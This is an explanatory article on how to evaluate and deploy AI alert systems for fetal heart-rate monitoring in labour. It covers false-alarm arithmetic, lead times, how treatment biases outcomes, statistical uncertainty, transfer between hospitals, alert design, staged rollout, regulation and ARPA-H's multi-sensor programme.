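A 12-hour labour has 36 epochs of 20 minutes. With *q* at 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. The chance is 30% for a six-hour labour and 77% for a 24-hour one.

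Real epochs are not independent, because a high score often follows another high score and some healthy fetuses have unusual heart-rate patterns throughout labour. The table shows how this changes the result for 12-hour labours. In every scenario, 2% of healthy epochs are high-risk, and consecutive high-risk epochs count as one alert.

| Pattern of high scores in healthy labours | Labours with at least one false alert | False alerts per 100 labours |
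|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 71 |
| 10% of fetuses have a rate of 11%, the rest 1% | 37% | 67 |
| 70% of high scores are followed by another | 21% | 23 |
| 90% of high scores are followed by another | 9% | 9 |

A false-positive rate of 2% per epoch can therefore produce false alerts in anywhere from a tenth to half of these labours. The second row also shows why a hospital needs both counts. Fewer women have an alert than in the first row, but staff receive almost as many alerts because the same women trigger them repeatedly.

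A hospital can find out which row applies to its own system by replaying whole labours, but not by using a formula, because a replay keeps each woman's epochs together.

### What a rate means for a shift

Staff experience alerts per shift, so the replay's rate needs one more step:

false alerts per shift = false alerts per monitored hour × women monitored × hours in the shift

A rate of 0.05 false alerts per monitored hour means one every 20 hours of monitoring. With ten women monitored throughout a 12-hour shift, that is an average of six false alerts per shift (0.05 × 10 × 12). If the alerts were independent, about one shift in 12 would have ten or more, and clustering would make such shifts more common.

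Correct alerts are much rarer. Monitoring ten women for a 12-hour shift gives 120 hours, equivalent to 12 ten-hour labours. If 5 in 1,000 labours end in compromise and the system detects half of them, staff will see one correct alert and 200 false ones about every 33 shifts. A midwife who works three shifts a week could go more than two months without being on duty for a correct alert.

The denominator of the false-alert rate should include only hours in which the system could produce a score. Suppose the system raises 50 false alerts in 1,000 hours of monitoring but has no score for 400 of those hours. The rate is 0.05 false alerts per hour if the hospital counts every hour and 0.083 if it counts only the hours with scores. If the hospital counts every hour, better sensors would raise the rate because the same model would score more hours and raise more false alerts.

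### Measuring how early an alert comes

Suppose an alert appears at 11:40, staff decide to operate at 13:20 and the baby is born at 13:50. The lead time before birth is 130 minutes. The alert came 100 minutes before the decision, so the software could have given staff at most 100 minutes of extra warning. The lead time that matters most runs from the alert to the last moment when action would still have prevented injury, but nobody can identify that moment from a recording.

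Time to detection is measured forward from a starting point, such as the beginning of the recording. In their FHR-LINet study, Mendis and colleagues introduced a version called "time to predict" and reported averages of 41 to 46 minutes into the last hour of recording. The Czech recordings end a median of five minutes before birth, so an alert at 45 minutes typically leaves about 20 minutes before birth. The researchers cite evidence that staff have roughly 5 to 30 minutes, depending on severity, before a compromised baby becomes extremely sick. An alert at 45 minutes would therefore help some babies but come too late for others.

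The average alert times are difficult to interpret because they include false alerts as well as correct ones. The first window ends after 15 minutes and the last after 60, so a system that alerted at a randomly chosen window would average 37.5 minutes, sooner than FHR-LINet. Faster alerts can also come with lower sensitivity. When the researchers used only the baseline heart rate in 15-minute windows, the average fell to 28 minutes, but this method detected 39.5% of compromised babies at a false-positive rate of 15%, compared with 49.5% for the network using the same windows.

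Measuring back from birth has a different problem, because a midwife who sees an alert doesn't know whether the birth is 20 minutes or nine hours away. Selecting only the last hour before birth removes most of the time in which false alerts could occur. The time of birth also depends on what staff do. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues excluded caesareans from their 2025 study for this reason. If an alert leads to a prompt caesarean, the earlier birth shortens the alert's measured lead time.

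A measure that staff could use would be based on what happens after each alert. For example, it could be the share of all alerts that are followed within two hours by the birth of a compromised baby. This share still depends on decisions about delivery, but it matches what a midwife needs to know when an alert appears.

Very early alerts can be counted as detections when they are only coincidences. Suppose a system alerts in the second hour of labour, the scores then stay low for seven hours, and the baby is born acidaemic. A simple count would record a detection with a lead time of at least seven hours. But the fetus may well have been fine for most of that time and run short of oxygen only near the end, which would make the alert a coincidence. The seven hours of low scores would also have reassured staff on the ward.

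Coincidences could account for many apparent detections. In the 2023 study of the five-epoch rule, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues had flagged 47.4% of babies with HIE by three hours before birth, but also 26.9% of healthy babies. If babies with HIE have the same background chance of an unrelated alert, the share with an alert that is due to their condition is:

(sensitivity − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate) = (0.474 − 0.269) / (1 − 0.269) = 28%

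By 40 minutes before birth the figure is 38%, compared with a sensitivity of 61.8%. The calculation assumes that the causes of alerts in healthy fetuses are equally common in the others and unrelated to HIE, which is only roughly true. It gives a reason to doubt that all the early detections were real, though it doesn't identify which were coincidences.

A replay can deal with this by counting a detection only if the segment was still open, or had reopened, within a set period before birth. Three hours might be reasonable if researchers choose it in advance. False alerts should still count at any time, because staff have to answer them all. A strict limit will reject some real warnings, since low scores after an alert may mean that staff reduced the oxytocin and the fetus recovered.

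### When treatment changes the outcome

A caesarean can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If the system alerts, staff operate and the baby is born with a normal pH, the replay counts the alert as a false positive. The baby may never have been in danger, or the operation may have come just in time, but the recording and the blood test are the same either way.

Fridman and Ben Shachar give an example in which the scores rose before a caesarean and the baby's pH was a healthy 7.26. They point out that the alert would have been appropriate if staff had operated because of the recording, but the data do not include the reason for the caesarean.

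A small number of rescued babies can change the results a great deal. In the Oxford cohort, staff carried out 2,984 operative births for suspected compromise in babies who were not severely compromised. Nobody knows what share of these babies the operations rescued, and it could be 0.1% or 5%. If it were 1%, the staff would have made 30 more correct decisions, raising their sensitivity from 38% (38 of 101) to 52% (68 of 131) and their positive predictive value from 1.3% to 2.3%.

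Treatment also affects which cases are left to detect. Staff deliver many babies with obviously abnormal recordings before serious harm occurs, so a larger share of the babies still born in poor condition had recordings that looked acceptable or deteriorated suddenly. A model may therefore appear less sensitive in a hospital with attentive staff, even if it recognises the same dangerous patterns there as elsewhere.

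Researchers have several partial remedies, and each one depends on an assumption that is hard to check:

| Remedy | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude caesareans | The remaining labours resemble the excluded ones | In the 2023 Californian study, 54.9% of babies with HIE were born by caesarean |
| Count caesareans as compromised | Staff operated because the fetus was in danger | Many caesareans are for stalled labour or other reasons |
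| Stop the clock when staff intervene and treat the outcome as unknown | Staff intervene regardless of risk | They intervene mainly when they are worried |
| Give extra weight to similar labours that staff left alone | The records contain every important reason for intervening | Staff leave few of the worst recordings alone |
| Ask experts to judge the apparent false alerts | Experts can recognise danger in a recording | They often disagree, and knowing the outcome biases them |

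Fridman and Ben Shachar used the second method to get more training data, labelling caesarean cases from another collection as compromised. This method is riskier in a test, because a model would score better by predicting what staff do.

Under the weighting method, if staff operated in three of every four labours with a certain pattern, each labour they left alone counts four times, to stand in for the three whose outcome without an operation is unknown. The estimate becomes unstable when staff operate in 99 of 100, because a single labour then represents a hundred. The expert review panel should see only the recording up to the alert, mixed with recordings that had no alert, and should not know the baby's condition.

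None of these methods can show what would have happened without treatment. It is more honest to calculate the results twice, counting every healthy baby delivered soon after an alert first as a false positive and then as a rescue. The true figure lies between the two results. If one system performs better than another under both assumptions, that ranking is fairly reliable. A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing babies' outcomes between groups, so nobody has to decide which alerts were correct.

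### How uncertain the results are

Even a large replay contains few compromised babies. For a sensitivity *p* measured in *n* cases, an approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

The Oxford staff detected 38 of 101 severely compromised babies, which gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of about 28% to 47%. The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 86.4% to 87.3%, because the same records contain 22,732 other babies. A study this large can therefore measure the false-positive rate precisely but leave sensitivity uncertain, because so few of the babies are severely compromised.

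For the same reason, a comparison can be conclusive about false alarms but not about missed cases, as happened when Georgieva and colleagues compared OxSys 1.5 with staff.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 50% to within 5 percentage points takes 384 cases. If 5 in 1,000 labours end in compromise, a hospital would need data from about 77,000 labours, or 26 years at a unit with 3,000 monitored births a year. For HIE at the Californian rate, it would need about 226,000 labours. Even a system that detects ten out of ten cases could have a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

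When two systems run on the same labours, only the cases on which they disagree help to show which is better, so the correct test, McNemar's, uses only those cases. If one system finds 20 babies that the other misses, and misses 10 that the other finds, the test uses those 30 labours, and the net gain of 10 could still be due to chance. In the FHR-LINet study, the test showed no significant difference in sensitivity between the growing window and a single reading of the whole hour at any of the four false-positive rates.

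Counting epochs as separate patients makes results look far more certain than they are. The number of independent observations is roughly:

effective number = total epochs / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of epochs per labour and *r* is the correlation between epochs from the same labour. With 1,000 labours of 36 epochs and a correlation of 0.3, the 36,000 epochs carry about as much information as 3,100 independent ones. Instead of using the formula, researchers can repeatedly draw whole labours at random, with replacement, and recalculate the results each time.

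Variation between training runs is another poor measure of uncertainty. The CTG-net researchers trained their model from 20 random starting points and report an AUC of 0.71 ± 0.04 on the later deliveries. Only 17 of those 380 deliveries were abnormal, and a standard approximation that accounts for this small number gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.85.

### Moving a system to another hospital

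A model tested at one hospital may have learned patterns specific to that hospital's staff or monitors. *Cross-Database Evaluation of Deep Learning Methods for Intrapartum Cardiotocography Classification* (Mendis, Karmakar and colleagues, 2025) compared six deep-learning models on 9,887 private recordings with pH measurements and on the 552 Czech recordings. A ResNet, a network with shortcuts between its layers that make it easier to train, performed best on both sets when it received one heart-rate value per second.

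The researchers also tested different ways to prepare the data. After they removed errors and filled gaps, some models improved significantly when they used the heart rate without the contractions. Leaving babies with an intermediate pH out of the training data did not significantly improve any model. These results help developers choose a design, but they do not show that a ward could use the same threshold in both places, because one model can outperform five others whatever its threshold.

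Studies of single models give an idea of how much performance changes:

| Model | Measure | Original hospitals | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG-net | AUC | 0.71 | 0.68 (Czech recordings) |
| Korean model | AUC for five-minute segments | 0.880 | 0.862, 0.895 and 0.862 (three hospitals) |
| Oxford network | Sensitivity at a 15% false-positive rate | 53% | 58% (Czech recordings) |

The changes are small, though the Czech comparisons are weak evidence. Only 78 of the 552 recordings met the selection criteria for CTG-net, and the Oxford test excluded babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.15. The Korean results are more convincing because they come from ordinary use at three hospitals, although all are in one country.

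None of these figures shows how a fixed threshold performs. The AUC doesn't use one, and a sensitivity "at a 15% false-positive rate" means that researchers chose the threshold that gave 15% in the new recordings. A hospital that used the old threshold might get a very different false-positive rate.

For example, suppose the scores of healthy and compromised babies follow bell curves of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of 0.76. One hospital sets its threshold to flag 10% of healthy labours. Every score is half a standard deviation higher at a second hospital and half a standard deviation lower at a third.

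| Hospital | AUC | Healthy labours flagged | Compromised labours flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 10% | 39% |
| All scores higher | 0.76 | 22% | 59% |
| All scores lower | 0.76 | 4% | 22% |

The model ranks babies equally well in all three wards. But the original threshold produces more than twice as many false alerts in one ward and misses nearly four-fifths of the compromised babies in another.

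Many ordinary differences could shift the scores. Monitors smooth the signal in different ways, and some hospitals use scalp electrodes more often than others. Induction, used in 39% of the Czech labours, brings stronger and more frequent contractions. Lovers and colleagues also mention clinical practice and socioeconomic factors. They warn that removing hospitals' identities to protect privacy makes it harder to adjust for such differences.

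The mix of patients can vary widely between datasets. *Objective interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography images using attention-guided convolutional neural networks* compares 1,622 births in a Chinese dataset with the 552 in the Czech one. Caesareans made up 47.9% of the Chinese births and 8.3% of the Czech births, while 62.9% of the Chinese cases and 92.0% of the Czech cases counted as normal. A threshold that gives a manageable number of alerts in one group could easily give too many or too few in the other.

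A hospital can check its false-alarm rate fairly easily before it switches the system on. If it replays 500 of its own healthy labours and finds alerts in 10% of them, the 95% interval is about 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate. If the rate is wrong, the hospital can adjust the threshold and confirm the new rate on a second set of labours. It can't check sensitivity the same way, because 500 typical labours would include only two or three compromised babies. Instead, it has to rely on larger studies elsewhere and assume that compromised babies' scores have shifted by about as much as healthy babies' scores.

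## Presenting alerts to staff and introducing them on a ward

After choosing a threshold and an alert rule, a hospital has to decide who receives each alert, what they see and what happens if nobody responds. Few published studies test these choices for fetal alerts, so much of the evidence comes from related systems and from research on how labour wards work.

### Who receives an alert, and how

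It makes sense to alert the midwife or nurse caring for the woman first, since someone in the room can check the sensor, read the CTG and help the woman change position. But the midwife can miss a bedside alert if she is with someone else, so many wards repeat alerts on a central screen. The 2022 Ockenden report on failures at an English hospital trust recommended making central CTG monitoring compulsory.

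*Where the Ockenden report goes wrong* opposes that recommendation because central monitoring can disrupt care and reduce the time midwives spend with women. In *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, an obstetrician recalls that central monitoring "removed human beings from the bedside". Both objections concern a screen that someone has to watch. Sending a message to the midwife's phone avoids the need to watch a screen, but interrupts whatever they are doing.

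Alerts could also go to the woman in labour, who is always in the room and can call for help. *Innovative Solutions Opening for Making Obstetric Care Smart* (2025), from the US government research agency ARPA-H, invites designs for a fetal monitor that alerts both the staff and the woman. At the accuracy of current models, however, well over nine in ten alerts for severe compromise would be false, and many women would be frightened needlessly.

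The table shows one possible design, with two levels of risk alert and separate alerts for a sudden fall in heart rate and for a lost signal. The waiting times in the last row are invented.

| | Review | Urgent decision | Sudden fall | No usable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lower risk threshold | Higher risk threshold | Over 15 beats per minute below baseline for 3 minutes | No score for one epoch |
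| First recipient | Midwife | Midwife and obstetrician | Midwife, senior midwife and obstetrician | Midwife |
| Channel | Quiet phone message | Phone alert with sound | Bedside alarm and phone alert with sound | Quiet phone message |
| If nobody acknowledges it | Senior midwife after 10 minutes | Senior obstetrician after 5 minutes | Emergency call after 1 minute | Senior midwife after 10 minutes |

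Acknowledging an alert should mean that a named person is going to the room. If staff can acknowledge it just to silence the phone, the software will stop escalating the alert before anyone has seen the woman.

Alert sounds and colours should match those of the ward's other equipment. Kelly, Lamé and colleagues (2024), in *Influences on safety of intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate monitoring practices*, list the lack of standard alerts and alarms among the hazards they found in 142 articles and 14 reports.

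### What an alert should show

A midwife who sees only a score knows that something may be wrong but not what to check. The alert could give the risk as a frequency, such as "about 1 in 50", and show whether it is rising, how long the episode has lasted and how much signal is missing. It should also open the section of CTG that the score is based on. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, recommend displaying uncertainty and keeping the original recording easy to access, though they present this in their review as good practice, not as a test result.

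Staff need more than the score and the CTG to interpret an alert. van der Scheer (2025) warns that too much attention to the heart rate can hide other developing risks, such as slow labour, bleeding or a fever in the mother. NICE's *Rationale and impact* also treats fetal monitoring as one part of the clinical picture. An alert could list these risk factors beside the score. If the model has already used them, the screen should make that clear, or staff may count the same risk factor twice.

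### A test of an AI display on 211 clinicians

Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues tested a display of this kind in *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*. The participants were 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainees from 23 countries, who read up to 100 of the public Czech recordings on a website between January 2024 and March 2025. As in the group's 2024 study, they used the last 45 minutes before birth to predict whether cord pH would be below 7.15.

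The website added the output of DeepCTG 1.0 to a random two-thirds of the recordings, different for each person. This simple model uses the highest and lowest baseline and the total area of accelerations and decelerations over the last 30 minutes. The display marked these features on the CTG, gave a risk from 0 to 100%, labelled the risk low (below 30%), moderate or high (above 80%), and showed how much each feature contributed to it.

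| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
| Predictions that differed from the model's | 41.0% | 31.6% |
| Model correct when they differed | 68.9% | 66.6% |

(The paper gives the two rates in the fourth row the other way round, but only this order produces its overall rate of 34.6%.)

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the small rise in specificity was not (*p* = 0.14). Success rates also varied less between clinicians when they used AI. Some of this difference is expected, because each clinician read half as many recordings without AI as with it, and rates vary more in small samples.

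Across both conditions, the model was correct in 67.5% of disagreements. Clinicians who rejected its advice were wrong twice as often as they were right. These figures imply that the model alone was about 71% accurate, roughly ten percentage points more accurate than clinicians who could see its answer.

It would be a mistake to expect the same results on a ward. Half of the 100 babies were acidaemic, whereas a ward might have 4% with a pH below 7.15 (an illustrative figure). If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, this would happen in 1,000 labours:

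| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acidaemic babies flagged (of 40) | 20 | 25 |
| Other babies flagged (of 960) | 396 | 372 |
| Flags that were correct | 5% | 6% |

In the test itself, 61% of the flags that clinicians raised with AI were correct. Sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because people who rarely see a bad outcome are harder to convince that one is coming.

The website also made the task easier than it is on a ward. Participants read one recording at a time, with no other patients to watch, and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust the model. They also knew the baby's birth weight, which staff can only estimate during labour. The researchers left out caesareans, and they had validated the model on the same Czech collection, which may overstate its accuracy. Above all, participants made one prediction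 per recording and never had to decide whether to act on it. The study is good evidence that clinicians will use some of a model's advice, but it can't show how many babies or operations that would affect.

### Checking a reading before paging a doctor

*Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* describes a filter that the University of Michigan built into its alert system for labour wards. The system monitored the mother's vital signs, not the fetus. When a reading crossed one of the most severe limits, the software waited ten minutes to let the nurse notice unprompted, then paged the nurse to check it. If the repeat reading was also abnormal, the software paged the doctors. It also paged the doctors if nobody had confirmed the reading within 30 minutes.

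In the 34 rooms where the researchers could recover every reading, the number of events fell a long way between the monitor and the obstetrician's pager:

| Events over 91 days | Number | One every |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that met standard warning criteria | 13,671 | 9.6 minutes |
| The same, without low oxygen and slow pulse | 8,073 | 16 minutes |
| Readings beyond Michigan's looser limits | 4,253 | 31 minutes |
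| Pages to obstetricians | 574 | 3.8 hours |

The nurses' checks explain only part of this. Dropping two kinds of alert and loosening the limits removed more than two-thirds of the events before any nurse was involved. The last step also reflects a pause in paging while women were pushing, and one episode could produce several abnormal readings. Across all 64 rooms, nurses received 1,180 pages and obstetricians 947. If nearly every doctor's page followed a nurse's page, only about a fifth of the problems ended before a doctor was paged. The ten-minute wait may have prevented more pages, by giving nurses time to repeat a bad reading before the first page.

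That filtering delayed alerts by 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not know whether the delay harmed anyone. In fetal monitoring, such a delay might be acceptable for a review alert about a slow deterioration. For a sudden fall in the heart rate, even a 10-minute delay would go past the nine-minute point at which NICE calls for a rapid birth.

Michigan's other changes also transfer badly to fetal monitoring. Pausing pages about the mother's vital signs during pushing makes sense, because pushing raises a healthy woman's pulse and blood pressure. But a fetal system that paused during pushing would send no alerts when oxygen shortage develops fastest.

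### Why an accurate alert may not lead to action

An alert can only shorten the time it takes someone to notice a problem. *Why is safety in intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring so hard?* draws on 325 hours of observation in three UK maternity units and 23 interviews, and describes monitoring as collective work. After reading the CTG, staff have to seek other opinions, agree on whether to worry, escalate the concern and get people to respond, and each of these steps can fail. A summary from THIS Institute, the Cambridge research group behind the study, adds that fatigue and pressure affect judgement, and that a colleague's second opinion may not fully make up for them.

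Kelly and colleagues found reports of senior staff who did not come when called, junior staff who were afraid to disagree, and labour wards with no bed for a woman whose condition had worsened. They did not grade the quality of these reports, and few of the studies investigated why a response was late. The review therefore identifies problems that can occur but does not establish how often each one harms a baby.

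Suppose an alert comes 60 minutes before injury becomes unavoidable. If the midwife takes 10 minutes to respond, the obstetrician 20 to arrive and the team 30 to deliver the baby, no time is left to decide what to do. Getting the obstetrician there in 10 minutes instead of 20 would help as much as an alert that came 10 minutes earlier, and it might be easier. The INFANT trial tested alerts that did not suggest a response, so it could not have fixed these delays.

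Short staffing can also make alerts less reliable. According to Kelly and colleagues, some units put low-risk women on CTG to cope with a heavy workload. Fetal compromise is rarer among these women, so a larger share of alerts will be false, and fewer staff will be free to answer them.

Waiting for certainty is another hazard. MNSI's *Safety spotlight* reports several investigations in which the time limits in NICE's guidance delayed the classification of a recording, and therefore the call for help. In its example, decelerations are already present when the CTG starts, so staff cannot know how long they have lasted. A persistence rule adds a second waiting period. Staff need to know that they can escalate a concern before the software alerts, and that the absence of an alert is not a reason to wait.

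### Letting staff silence or override alerts

If 5% of alerts are correct, staff who dismissed every one would be right 19 times in 20, and acting on every one would cause a great deal of needless harm. That is a good reason to let staff override alerts. They may also have information that the model lacks, for example that the sensor has just slipped. Santangelo and colleagues write that in most legal systems clinicians must still exercise their own judgement when they use AI.

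Because most alerts are false, a midwife could correctly dismiss every one for weeks and be poorly prepared for a true one. This makes overriding dangerous, even when a high share of overrides are correct. To judge whether overriding is safe, the hospital needs to count how many compromised babies had an alert that someone dismissed.

Santangelo and colleagues also point out that the right to override an alert is of little use if staff have no time to review it, and that rank may decide whose judgement prevails. A junior midwife who thinks an alert is correct needs a way to get a second opinion when a senior colleague dismisses it.

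Staff may override alerts more often for some women than for others. *Intersectional dynamics and care disparities in intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring* draws on 18 interviews with UK midwives, student midwives and obstetricians. Its themes include stereotypes, bias and the use of CTG findings to justify a course of action staff already preferred. Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but a hospital can compare its own override rates across ethnic and language groups.

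A sensible compromise is to separate silencing an alert from closing it. Anyone could stop the sound for a few minutes while the message stayed on the screen. Closing the alert would require a brief reason, such as a sensor fault or treatment already under way, and closing an urgent alert would also require a second person to agree. The alert should return if the risk rises further. Michigan's system lets staff change the limits for one patient and marks that patient with an icon, so the next shift can see that the limits were changed.

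Recording every override may lead some staff to operate because they do not want their name beside a dismissed alert. Kelly and colleagues found that fear of litigation encourages defensive practice. The hospital should therefore track operative births after alerts as closely as it tracks overrides.

### Introducing the system in stages

Replaying old recordings cannot reveal network faults or show how staff react to alerts. If a hospital introduces the alerts gradually, it can find such problems while few women are exposed to them.

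| Stage | Who sees the alerts | Main question | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody caring for the women | Does the system work on live data, and how often would it alert? | Missing scores, late alerts or too many alerts |
| Local threshold setting | Nobody caring for the women | Does the adjusted threshold give the expected rate in new labours? | The rate is still outside the agreed range |
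| Limited use | Staff in a few rooms, with extra support | Do staff respond, and what do they do? | Unanswered alerts, or care suffers elsewhere |
| Trial | Staff in randomly chosen hospitals | Are babies and mothers better off? | Clear harm, or clear benefit |

During silent running, the software processes every monitored labour while staff care for the women as usual. A unit with 3,000 monitored births a year would have about 750 in three months. As with a replay, these births are enough to check the false-alarm rate but far too few to measure sensitivity.

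Silent running also shows what the alerts could add. If the hidden alert usually comes after the midwife has called an obstetrician, even an accurate system may be of little use.

A hidden alert creates a difficult case if the baby is later born in poor condition. Before starting, the hospital and its ethics committee should agree on who will review these cases and how soon. Showing staff only the alerts that look convincing would spoil the measurement, and nobody yet knows whether those alerts do more good than harm. Staff should still receive ordinary warnings about signal loss or the wrong heartbeat.

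Limited use will produce complaints, and the hospital should check them against data before changing anything. Michigan made a prototype available in June 2016 and finished the paging rules in April 2017. In between, it dropped the pages for low oxygen and slow pulse because most users thought they were false. The users may well have been right, but the paper doesn't report how many of the dropped pages were for real problems.

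The trial should randomise whole hospitals, so that what staff learn from the alerts does not carry over to the control group. But women in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so the sample size needs the same correction as epochs from the same labour. If the trial randomised individual women, it would need about 20,000 in each arm to detect a 30% fall in INFANT's main outcome. With 3,000 women per hospital each year and a correlation of only 0.001 between their outcomes (an invented figure), the correction multiplies that number by 1 + 2,999 × 0.001, or about 4. Each arm would then need about 80,000 women, which is 27 hospitals for a year.

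Stopping rules work best for common events. If 24% of women normally have a caesarean, the rate in 500 labours should fall between about 20% and 28%, so a rise to 30% would stand out. Severe harm is too rare for this. With 2.5 compromised babies expected in 500 labours, six or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The hospital should review the case of every compromised baby, including those who never had an alert, rather than wait for a pattern.

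The hospital has to continue these counts after the trial. Every month, it should know how many compromised babies the system missed, how many alerts staff overrode and what share of monitored time had no score. It should return the system to silent running whenever it introduces a new version of the model or new monitors.

### Device rules

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses a signal from a monitor, so a CTG risk model counts as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared even Michigan's system, which mostly compares vital signs with fixed limits. A trial of a system without clearance may need the FDA's permission first, through an investigational device exemption.

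According to Santangelo and colleagues, the Medical Device Regulation and data-protection law already apply in the European Union. The AI Act's requirements for medical devices that use AI will apply from August 2028. New product-liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but whether a clinician was at fault is still a matter of national law.

Great Britain regulates software for diagnosis or monitoring under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, amendments have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more closely after sale and report serious incidents sooner. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

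Regulatory approval covers the manufacturer's stated use of the product but doesn't establish that its alert threshold suits a particular ward. A hospital that wants to change the threshold should first ask the manufacturer which settings the approval allows, because using other settings could leave the hospital responsible for an untested device.

### Combining new fetal signals

Better presentation of alerts cannot add information that the CTG lacks. In June 2026, ARPA-H chose eight teams for a four-year, $90.7 million programme called Making Obstetric Care Smart. Three are developing tests to assess risk on admission. ARPA-H has asked the other five to contribute to a wireless monitor that records heart rate and contractions and adds at least two other fetal sensors. For example, Wavelet Medical is measuring fetal brain activity, and Tulane University is using light and sound to assess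 the fetus's oxygen level.

A third team, led from Dartmouth and Columbia, is building a belt and an ear sensor that separate the mother's signals from the baby's, which could reduce confusion between the two heartbeats. Dartmouth (2026) says that AI will combine the data into one reading, with a likely cause and suggested next steps.

ARPA-H plans to start testing in June 2027 how to combine the programme's new signals into a single result (Health Data Management, *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027*, 2026). The teams still have to work out which signals they can measure reliably, how to show the result and whether staff can interpret it in time.

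How much a second signal helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two signals err independently, their evidence multiplies:

odds after both signals = odds before × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂

*LR* is the likelihood ratio, which for a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A signal with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 8. One positive signal raises a risk of 0.5% to about 4%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 24%. The second signal adds much less if both sensors fail whenever the mother moves.

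ARPA-H has set demanding targets for detecting oxygen shortage, using cord pH as the reference:

| | First year | Second year | Final two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Time to display a result | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 second |

ARPA-H's *MOCS Frequently Asked Questions* describes its accuracy measures as conceptual and gives no formula for them, so it is unclear whether the final targets apply to whole labours or to shorter periods. Suppose 5 in 1,000 babies are compromised. If the targets apply to whole labours, about half of all alerts will be correct. If they apply to independent 20-minute epochs, about 14% of healthy ten-hour labours will have a false alert, and only about 3% of labours with an alert will involve a compromised baby. The call for proposals also defines sensitivity for the admission test as the chance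 that a woman with a positive result will have complications, which is the positive predictive value.

ARPA-H also wants the monitor's suggested treatments, other than caesarean, to resolve at least 85% of episodes of suspected oxygen shortage. False alarms usually resolve regardless of what staff do, so a monitor that raised many false alarms could reach this target even if its advice were useless. Testing the advice properly would require a comparison group whose staff did not receive it. The programme ends with early clinical trials, so a large trial of babies' outcomes would come in the 2030s at the earliest.
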